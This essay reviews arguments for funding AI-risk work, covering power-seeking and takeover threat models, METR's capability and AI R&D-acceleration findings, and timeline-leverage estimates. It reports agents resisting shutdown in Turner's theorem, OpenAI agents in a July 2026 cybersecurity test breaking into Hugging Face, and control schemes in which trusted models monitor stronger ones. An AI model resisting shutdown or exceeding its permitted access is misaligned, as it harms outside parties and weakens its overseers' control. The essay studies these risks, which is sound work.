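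The other defence is a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain class of decision problems, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is one outcome, or enter a room and choose between two others. If we assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes at random, shutting down is best only a third of the time. If the room offers 99 outcomes, this falls to 1%. Turner and colleagues infer that agents will tend to resist being switched off, and conjecture that they will also gather resources at other agents' expense.

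Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a closed network of 900 harmless outcomes, such as counting different sheep. By the same reasoning, an agent with random values facing the room with 99 outcomes would now enter Dreamland about 90% of the time and stay there. If that's right, the danger is easy to remove. Thorstad is inclined to think it's absurd, in which case the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Training doesn't assign values at random, just as a decent person doesn't become more likely to commit a crime against an old lady because someone has thought of more crimes.

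Dreamland is a strong objection to the theorem as a prediction about real systems. The appeal to moral understanding is weaker, because a model can explain why something is wrong and still do it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, later investigated how the agents had reasoned and worked together, according to its *Featured Research*. Whatever the agents understood about right and wrong, it didn't stop them from harming an outside company. They didn't try to take control of humanity, so the incident is much better evidence of ordinary power-seeking than of the catastrophic kind.

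Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, which leaves open how likely it is. He notes that instrumental convergence supports two of Carlsmith's claims, one about the difficulty of alignment and one about seeking power. If his objections made each of these ten times less likely, the 5% would fall to 0.05%, half the figure that Greaves and MacAskill used. Assuming 10¹⁴ future lives, and that $1 billion could still remove a hundredth of the risk, AI safety would still look about 2,000 times as cost-effective as bednets. But an estimate made by scaling down a guess deserves less trust than one based on evidence, and a funder who discounts poorly supported estimates should discount this one heavily. The danger that people will use AI to seize power doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, so Thorstad's objections don't affect the first of the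 four claims, even if they are completely right.

### What AI systems can do now

METR tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this measure in November with much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach ten weeks in a year and a hundred weeks, or about two years of work, in two years.

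The same update gives a reason to doubt such extrapolations. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), developers have improved models mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and badly in work where success is hard to define or takes years to see, such as choosing a research direction.

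Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the measured trend is misleading about real work. He cites OpenAI's data on how its own researchers use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that the models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicted. It fell even further behind the forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research is fully automated within a few years. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because the answers have to be marked automatically.

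This is good evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of what an AI employee can do, but weaker evidence that progress is slow. Four months is a short period, and researchers may give their models harder problems as the models improve, which would hide some of the gain.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI that can do AI research could bring other advances sooner. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and gave METR access to internal data and staff from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

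That figure is very uncertain. On Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores, METR estimated a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

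METR is confident that the extra speed didn't come from faster growth in computing power, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the rate is 1.9 times what it was and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would be about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.6. The same calculation with the 1.4 estimate gives about 1.3. Either effect would be remarkable for a technology this new, but both are smaller than "twice as fast" suggests.

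They are also far smaller than what Anthropic's staff believe. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, a person who did two-fifths of a job 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed would finish the whole job only 1.6 times as fast.

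People disagree widely about what comes next. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

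### Limits on the feedback loop

Whether the acceleration will sustain itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research, that each doubling of its ability doubles the research effort, and that the first doubling takes a year. If every further doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are, so progress would keep accelerating until it met some physical limit. If every further doubling needs 2.5 times as much effort, the second takes 15 months, the third takes longer still, and progress slows down.

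Thorstad's 2025 paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that an explosion is unlikely. Good ideas become harder to find in most fields, and a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Past exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. These are good reasons not to assume that research effort will grow faster than the difficulty of making progress. METR's findings don't refute them, since either version of the example could produce a moderate speed-up over one year near the beginning.

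But the case for AI doesn't require an explosion. AGI that arrived in 2050 after slow progress could still enforce a constitution. When MacAskill wrote his essay in August 2025, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. If Thorstad is right, a funder has more time and a stronger reason to save some of its money, and needs to worry less about a small group suddenly pulling ahead of everyone else.

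Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against the claim that AI could soon decide the future. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect hospitals, courts and armies to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people can keep control of capable systems by limiting what those systems can do. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks.

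AI companies are an exception to slow adoption because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they build it, and METR's report describes them doing so. An AI company could therefore become far more capable while hospitals were still using older software. To lastingly determine the future's course, though, AI would eventually need control of weapons, factories or governments, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger in those areas. Davidson and colleagues also expect armies to be cautious, but they worry that a military rival's progress would make generals hurry. Benchmarks can't settle how long caution would last under that pressure, because that is a judgement about politics.

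The evidence supports taking seriously the possibility of AGI within the next decade, but not assuming it will arrive by then. A funder might reasonably put the chance of AGI by the mid-2030s at 20% or at 60%. That threefold range matters little when comparing AI with asteroid detection, where the differences are many thousandfold, but it matters more to a student deciding whether to finish a degree.

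### Whether the outcome is still open

An event can be decisive and near while leaving nothing for anyone to do. Suppose that a given effort always shifts the log-odds of a good outcome, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by the same small amount, e. The probability p then changes by roughly:

p × (1 − p) × e

At p = 50% this is 0.25e. At 99% or 1% it is about 0.01e, so the same effort achieves a twenty-fifth as much. People who are sure that AI will be safe and people who are sure that it will kill everyone both have less reason to work on it than people who are unsure. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance should expect their effort to have about a fifth of the effect it would have at 50%. The formula is only an illustration, since some actions might matter most when things look nearly hopeless, but it shows why a higher estimate of the danger doesn't automatically mean more leverage.

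Experts disagree widely, which suggests that the outcome isn't settled, or at least that nobody knows how it has been settled. Recent politics also suggests this. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading laboratories to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it. Companies that have publicly agreed to slow down are easier to influence than ones that have refused. But METR found that Anthropic was speeding up during the months when Amodei made the appeal, so the agreement may have little effect while each company fears falling behind the others.

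In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that longtermists give up on the most important choice. They accuse people on both sides of the debate of technological determinism. Once writers treat AGI as inevitable, they ask how to align it and stop asking whether companies should build it, or under what conditions. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that AGI must arrive. Someone who gives it a 60% chance doesn't assume this, and can still consider policies that would lower that chance. If Müller and Spielkamp are right that parliaments can still choose, the outcome is more open than many longtermists believe, and political work has more leverage.

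The opportunity to act may end before AGI arrives. Davidson and colleagues say that protections against coups must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with one. They add that nobody yet knows who would benefit from a coup, which gives even powerful leaders a reason to accept rules that bind everyone. A leader who already had loyal AI systems would have less reason to accept such rules.

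### What outside effort has achieved

METR's work with Anthropic is a useful test of whether outsiders can influence an AI company. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. METR then received much wider access.

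In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

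The assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. From that modest effort, the public learned that an important official statement had been too reassuring. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company would publish its own analysis of its progress and take new steps on safety and security.

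METR deserves only part of the credit for this. McCandlish says that Anthropic began the process itself because it expected progress to accelerate, and a company that invites inspection is probably one of the easier ones to influence. He also defended removing the evidence, arguing in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what caused the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. That is a real danger, but removing the evidence lets the company decide what outsiders can use against it. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although it accepts free use of the companies' models.

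The record on legislation is mixed too. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, but the governor vetoed it after several large AI companies objected. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Campaigners for the first bill can claim some credit for the second. In Washington, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

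Müller and Spielkamp describe another route to influence, which they regard as a problem. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) placed a technology specialist in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. For a funder interested in leverage, this is a cheap way to get advice to an important senator. But the placement may have changed nothing, since Heinrich would have needed advisers anyway and no comprehensive AI law resulted.

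These cases suggest that a few well-placed people can change what a laboratory discloses or what a legislature considers, but they provide no way to estimate how much a disclosure or a reporting rule reduces the chance of catastrophe. After five years and a great deal of spending, Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk is therefore still a guess.

### How crowded the field has become

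Greaves and MacAskill made their estimate for AI when one major foundation was spending less than $30 million a year on AI risk. By 2023, Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety, according to an overview from that year cited by Müller and Spielkamp. In 2024, Politico reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had received $665 million. Governments have also become involved, with Britain leading an international research programme called the Alignment Project, and the AI companies employ their own safety researchers. Anthropic's recent stock market listing may also have created some rich donors who care about the subject.

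These figures mix a running total, a single gift and public programmes, so adding them up wouldn't give yearly spending. They make a tenfold increase since 2020 quite plausible, but a thousandfold increase, to about $30 billion a year, is hard to believe.

If returns are logarithmic, the effect of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. The table shows how this changes the estimate that assumes 10¹⁴ future lives, if everything else stays the same.

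| Yearly spending compared with 2020 | Expected lives saved per $100 | Multiple of bednets |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 | 4,000 |
| 10 times | 10 | 400 |
| 100 times | 1 | 40 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 | 4 |

AI work would still save far more lives per dollar than bednets under any plausible amount of crowding. Its advantage over other long-term work is less certain. The highest estimate of pandemic risk, 1 in 50 per century, implied that pandemic work would save about nine lives per $100. A tenfold increase in AI spending would lower the return on AI work to roughly that level. A funder who gives that estimate some weight shouldn't assume that the next dollar is better spent on AI.

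The risk estimate may have changed as well. Greaves and MacAskill used a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, whereas the AI specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction alone. If money could remove the same share of the larger risk, using 3% would multiply every figure in the middle column by 30, more than offsetting a tenfold increase in spending. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would offset less than half of that increase. Much of the disagreement about whether AI safety is now too crowded is this older disagreement about the size of the risk.

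AI systems might also crowd the field by doing safety research themselves. METR's November results suggest that this hasn't happened for work that needs judgement, since its staff found no use for any of the tests that models had designed. People who can design good tests are still scarce, while routine programming for the same projects is becoming cheap. So the average return in the field can fall while the return to some kinds of work rises.

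### The objection from present harms

Other critics accept that AI matters but object to ranking its distant effects above its present ones. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI distorts debates about what AI is doing to society today. Müller and Spielkamp make a similar complaint about longtermists, arguing that hypothetical catastrophes can draw politicians' attention away from people living near new data centres, workers who train AI systems for poor pay and in poor conditions, and victims of discriminatory algorithms.

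Critics also accuse longtermists of false precision. When researchers survey experts about the chance of human-level AI, they collect opinions about something that has never happened, and putting those opinions into a formula doesn't turn them into measurements. The criticism is correct, and it applies to nearly every number in the case for AI. But leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the uncertainty. A government that ignores the possibility of an AI-enabled coup is implicitly estimating that the chance is too small to matter, and nobody can check that estimate against past frequencies either.

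Müller and Spielkamp suggest that quantifying risks favours dangers with short, simple causes. In their example, human rights violations could weaken a democracy, which could then fail to cooperate with others, and this could leave the world unable to deal with a later threat. They consider this chain about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI and say that longtermists give it much less attention. Carlsmith's argument about misaligned AI has six steps, so length can't be the reason to prefer it. To be consistent, longtermists should estimate both chains in the same way, and some already come close when they study how AI could help a leader destroy a democracy.

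The paper's most political charge is that a focus on long-term risks suits AI companies because it costs them nothing today. This was more convincing when the debate was mostly about research grants. A coordinated slowdown would cost the companies a great deal, and several of them fought SB 1047. Still, a company can use the safety research it funds to look responsible while resisting rules on discrimination or working conditions, and outsiders should judge it on both.

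A deeper disagreement concerns rights. Müller and Spielkamp deny that a large enough expected benefit can outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. Greaves and MacAskill allow for such limits, and hardly any AI safety work violates anyone's rights, so the two sides mostly disagree about where to put money and attention. Someone who puts justice towards people now alive first can reasonably choose to work on present harms. They will sometimes support the same measures as a longtermist. For example, rules against using government AI for partisan ends would protect citizens from surveillance now and make a later seizure of power harder.

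## Choosing a target within work on AI

People who decide to work on AI still have to choose what to aim for. They can try to prevent a catastrophe such as an AI takeover, or try to improve the futures in which humanity avoids one. They also need to choose which AGI arrival date to plan for, because a programme that introduces teenagers to AI safety might be ideal if AGI arrived in 2035 but nearly useless if it arrived in 2027.

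### Bostrom's rule and the assumption behind it

Bostrom proposed a simple rule, Maxipok, for choosing between preventing catastrophe and improving the future. It tells anyone pursuing the impartial good to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it counts only existential impact, and so would mistakenly form the Strong World Government.

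Such mistakes would be rare if all surviving futures were about equally good. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call a precise version of this assumption Dichotomy. On this view, possible futures form two clusters, one with almost no value and one with very high value, and nobody can bring about a future outside them. If every future were worth either between 0 and 0.02 or between 0.98 and 1, improving the good futures could gain at most 0.02, and raising the chance of a good future by three percentage points would gain more.

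MacAskill and Assadi give three serious arguments for Dichotomy, though the assumption looks false at first sight. A dictator who permanently controlled the whole world could make it wonderful, horrible or anything in between, depending on what they wanted.

### Three defences of the two clusters

Bostrom's own reason was that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. If so, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible would go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

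A more careful version of the argument models how people spend money. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(x) + y/1,000, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. They spend the first 1,000 units on themselves, because until then another unit adds more satisfaction than the 1/1,000 it would add if spent on moral causes. Everything beyond that goes to moral causes, so someone with a billion units spends 99.9999% of them that way. In a rich enough future, even people with weak moral motives would therefore spend nearly everything on moral causes.

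But they might be wrong about what morality requires, and fill a galaxy with temples to their god. Some selfish desires also keep growing with wealth. A person might want to collect star systems, for example, and if many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. So the argument gives us reason to think people will probably use vast resources for something other than comfort, but not that they will use them well.

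The next defence is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. Besides the costs of such a limit for any moral theory, this defence needs the limit to fall within a fairly narrow range. Suppose that history so far contains 1 unit of wellbeing, that surviving futures would contain between 1,000 and a billion, and that the value of a total w is w/(w + c):

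- If c is 10, the world so far has 9% of the maximum value and every surviving future has at least 99%. Dichotomy holds.
- If c is 0.01, the world already has 99% of the maximum, so there is little left to gain from survival.
- If c is a million, surviving futures range from 0.1% to 99.9% of the maximum, and Dichotomy fails.

Even with a limit in the right place on how good the future can be, outcomes would form two clusters only if there were also a limit on how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi think badness has no limit, so some futures could be far worse than extinction and differ enormously from each other.

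The last defence is that the best way to use resources may produce over a thousand times as much value as nearly any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If the defence is right, a civilisation that made valorium would have an extremely valuable future, and the futures of civilisations that didn't would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

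They find the evidence mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. Both patterns could hold, since cuddling newborn twins may be less than twice as good as cuddling one baby, while either is vastly better than ice cream.

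MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a choice between two options. The first guarantees you ten years as good as the best experiences of your life so far. The second gives you a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. If you prefer the guarantee, you presumably don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than your own best. But people may be unable to imagine such an experience. There was also little evolutionary pressure to make extreme joy easy to feel, because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a minute but can't gain nearly as much in that time. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about valorium.

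They do reject one tempting argument for it, that almost every likely arrangement of matter is worthless because almost every possible one is. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars reliably because it is trying to.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide the resources of space between them. Interstellar distances might make star systems easy to defend, so the first division could last indefinitely. Suppose that groups who make valorium get 30% of the stars and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future is then worth 30% of the maximum, which is in neither cluster. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to that point, giving those groups another 1% of the stars adds 0.8 percentage points to the expected value of the future, while raising the chance of survival by one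 percentage point adds only 0.3.

This is the best argument against Dichotomy, because it applies however good valorium is and however strongly some societies converge on making it. But it assumes that someone today can change the shares in a predictable direction. That may be feasible if three governments divide up space, but much harder if a million independent groups do.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that nobody should be confident about how value is distributed across possible futures. Someone who gives 50% to a theory with two clusters and 50% to one with a smooth spread should think there is a substantial chance of a future with intermediate value. A defender of Maxipok might reply that the best futures would be far better if valorium exists, so the valorium theory should dominate the average even if it is unlikely. But the same reasoning would give still more weight to a theory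 on which the best use of resources is 100,000 times better than the rest, and more again to one on which it is ten billion times better. Anyone who defends Maxipok this way would have to accept this fanaticism about moral theories.

### Reasons to put catastrophe first anyway

These replies show that Dichotomy isn't nearly certain, but a person can reject it and still put extinction or takeover first. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which one bad result in an invented case doesn't refute. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a much stricter claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions every near-best action is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Refuting that claim doesn't give funders a better rule.

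Preventing some lock-ins also counts under Maxipok, because a permanent dictatorship that wasted nearly all of humanity's potential would itself be an existential catastrophe. If most harmful lock-ins are that bad, the two sides will usually fund the same projects. They disagree about smaller losses, such as the 5% in the Strong World Government example.

Preventing catastrophe also has a practical advantage over promoting better values. Rival governments that disagree about religion, democracy and the rights of machines can all agree that they don't want to die or lose power to an AI. A campaign for better values has opponents from the start, and its supporters could be wrong about which values are better.

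People disagree about where AI takeover belongs in this debate. During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), participants discussed whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by increasing the value of futures "where we survive". One contributor to the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week*, who thought AI risk deserved the most attention, answered that work on it is almost entirely about the second, because AI systems would carry on after a takeover even if every human died. Someone who rejects Maxipok and cares mainly about the quality of the future can therefore still spend a career on preventing takeover.

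To compare the two kinds of work, let S be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and F the value of the future if it is avoided, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value is S × F. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01F, and raising F by one point adds 0.01S. Work on survival is therefore better only if the same effort raises S by more than S/F times as much as it would raise F. In the table, the first three rows use pairs of figures from MacAskill, and the last two show more optimistic views of the future.

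| Chance of survival (S) | Value given survival (F) | Gain from perfecting F, relative to guaranteeing survival | Points of S worth one point of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 times | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times | 99 |
| 80% | 50% | 4 times | 1.6 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.2 times | 0.8 |

In the top row, raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the entire risk of catastrophe. In the bottom row, which is close to what Dichotomy implies, survival deserves priority unless improving the future is easier. MacAskill's own views are close to the top row, and he thinks that people neglect improving the future more than they neglect survival, since almost everyone has selfish reasons to avoid a disaster in their lifetime. He still places the two kinds of work only "in the same ballpark" because he has doubts about tractability.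 That caution is justified, since there is little evidence of anyone changing F by even one point on purpose, and a factor of 8 is small compared with the uncertainty about tractability.

### The work each side favours

People who prioritise preventing AI takeover mostly favour technical work on keeping AI systems under control. One approach uses weaker models that people already trust to restrain stronger ones. The trusted models can monitor the stronger ones, help train them, find security holes before the stronger models do, and assist with alignment research. Those who worry about extinction from other causes also work on preventing war and engineered pandemics.

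People who want to improve the futures in which humanity survives work more on who will control AI and how they will use it. Forethought suggests that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, require it to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and limit even senior executives' access to the most capable systems. It also proposes communication tools that a regime couldn't easily censor. Another suggestion is that democratic allies of the United States build more data centres and chip factories. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and a stronger position would give such countries more say over what happens after superintelligence.

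Both sides work on the behaviour of AI systems, but with different goals. To prevent takeover, it may be enough for a system to accept correction and obey. MacAskill also wants it to have good values of its own and be able to reflect on them, because an obedient system would help a dictator too. He aims for "viatopia" rather than a blueprint for an ideal society. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions carefully, so that society can find its own way to something better.

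The two goals sometimes conflict. Developing superintelligence in a single project could make takeover less likely by preventing a reckless race, but whoever ran the project might end up governing the world. Speeding up AI in democracies could keep autocracies from dominating, but it would leave less time for safety research.

Slowing down the most dangerous stage of AI development would help with both goals, if countries could agree to it. Forethought suggests that the United States might promise to share the benefits with China in return for China letting it go first. It argues that keeping 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. Both give an expected 80% of the pie, so the argument depends on the last fifth mattering less than the rest. That seems right for a country's prosperity, but a leader who wants to dominate the world might disagree. Measures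 that serve both goals are an obvious place to start for a funder who can't choose between them.

### Leverage and likelihood of an arrival date

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note published that January, MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three dates by which AI systems might be able to do all AI research and development:

- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very probably be in front. The world would look much as it does now, progress after automation would probably be very fast, and there would be little time to use AI workers for safety research before superintelligence.
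- By the end of 2035, the United States would probably still lead, but China might have overtaken it. Society would have had about a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation would probably be slower.
- By the end of 2045, either country would be about equally likely to lead. People who work on AI safety would have had nearly 20 more years to learn and save, though they might have less influence over whoever was building AI.

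MacAskill and Taylor estimate leverage on the assumption that a given date is correct, and leave its likelihood for later. This lets people who disagree about when AI will arrive share an estimate of what they could do in each case. It also avoids the mistake of planning only for the most likely date. For work against takeover, the expected gain from effort aimed at one date is:

q × d × K

Here q is the probability of that date, d is how much the effort would reduce the chance of takeover if the date is right, and K is the value of the future without a takeover. People who argue for planning around early dates often point out that few others are doing so and that the risk is higher, both of which are reasons to expect a large d. MacAskill and Taylor think K has received too little attention.

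### The January 2026 estimate

To estimate K, they assume that nearly all of the future's expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future. They then multiply the chances of avoiding four obstacles, each conditional on humanity having avoided a takeover and the obstacles above it in the table. A copy of the note on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, explains that 0 on the scale is the value of the future after a takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future.

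| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't seize nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other lasting catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
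| Value of the future without takeover (K), as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, effort aimed at 2027 is better when its d × K is larger. On Taylor's figures:

d₂₀₂₇ × 0.21 > d₂₀₃₅ × 0.27

Dividing both sides by 0.21 and by d₂₀₃₅ shows that d₂₀₂₇ must be more than 1.29 times d₂₀₃₅. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 0.068/0.044, or about 1.54. Someone who could cut the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore aim at 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario, or 1.5 points on MacAskill's figures.

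The threshold is then proportional to the relative likelihood of the two dates. For someone who thinks 2035 is three times as likely as 2027, the reduction must be 3.9 times as large on Taylor's figures, or 4.6 times as large on MacAskill's.

Taylor's total for 2045 is printed as 0.14, but her factors (0.75, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40) multiply to about 0.157. This lowers the ratio between 2035 and 2045 from the printed 1.93 to about 1.72, so effort aimed at 2045 has to cut the risk by 72% more than effort aimed at 2035. MacAskill's factors for 2045 give 0.042, slightly below his printed 0.043. Neither correction changes the order of the three dates or affects the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

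Their totals for 2027 differ about fivefold, mostly because MacAskill gives some weight to the view that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies have good enough starting values. This lowers his figures for every date, so it affects the ratios much less. The ratios depend more on who might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining one and, if it does, a 22% risk of a coup. She gives China a 10% chance and, if it succeeds, about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. By 2045 she expects less danger of an American coup, but puts China's chance of dominance at 50%.

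Readers may doubt that forecasts about China are reliable enough to affect the results this much. If the top row used the same risk for Chinese dominance as for American dominance, Taylor's value would be about 0.31 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2045. The rows would stay in the same order, although some of her lower rows also depend partly on views about China.

Forethought calls the note rough and says it has limited confidence in the methods and conclusions. MacAskill and Taylor initially expected later dates to have the highest K, because an early arrival seemed so chaotic. They now say that a different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank 2027 highest. They call several of their inputs "illegible guesses". They consider their main contribution to be the point that K belongs in the calculation, which doesn't depend on the numbers in the table being right.

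### Who should plan for which date

The other part of the comparison is d, which depends on the person's resources. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be 2 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and 6 to 56 times as large in 2045. A slower transition might also let funders pay for AI systems to do safety research, and they could add thousands of these systems far faster than they could recruit people. But governments and other donors will probably spend more by then too, leaving fewer good opportunities, and the risk may be lower.

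MacAskill and Taylor's advice, all of it tentative, varies with the kind of work:

- People who already know the field well and can start direct work against takeover should focus on early dates. Skilled workers would be scarcer than money in the 2027 scenario, so such people may well exceed the threshold of 29% or 54%.
- Funders who want to prevent takeover should plan for dates closer to 2035, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars within a year or two.
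- People who want to improve surviving futures should plan for later dates, such as 2045.

The last recommendation is the weakest. An improvement in surviving futures matters only if humanity avoids takeover, which MacAskill and Taylor think is more likely if AI arrives later. If the chance of avoiding it is 80% for arrival in 2027 and 95% for 2045, the same improvement is worth 19% more in the later scenario, but a 16% loss of influence would cancel the gain. They expect some loss of influence, because many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies and would find it harder to reach a government project or a Chinese one. They also say they don't know whether people could improve the future more or less if AI arrived later.

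In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney finds the reasons to plan for early dates slightly stronger overall. He suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Someone with a 30th percentile of 2030 and a median of 2034 would then plan mainly for 2030.

Delaney's reasons depend partly on how dangerous AI is. If the overall risk is low, most of the remaining danger may come from AI arriving unusually early, so people trying to prevent disaster should concentrate on that case. If the risk is very high, humanity's best chance may be that AI arrives late, and people should prepare for the cases in which their work could succeed. He also thinks that people with the same forecasts should specialise in different arrival dates. Staff at AI companies and in important government jobs are well placed to act soon, whereas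 a school pupil can do far more in 15 years.

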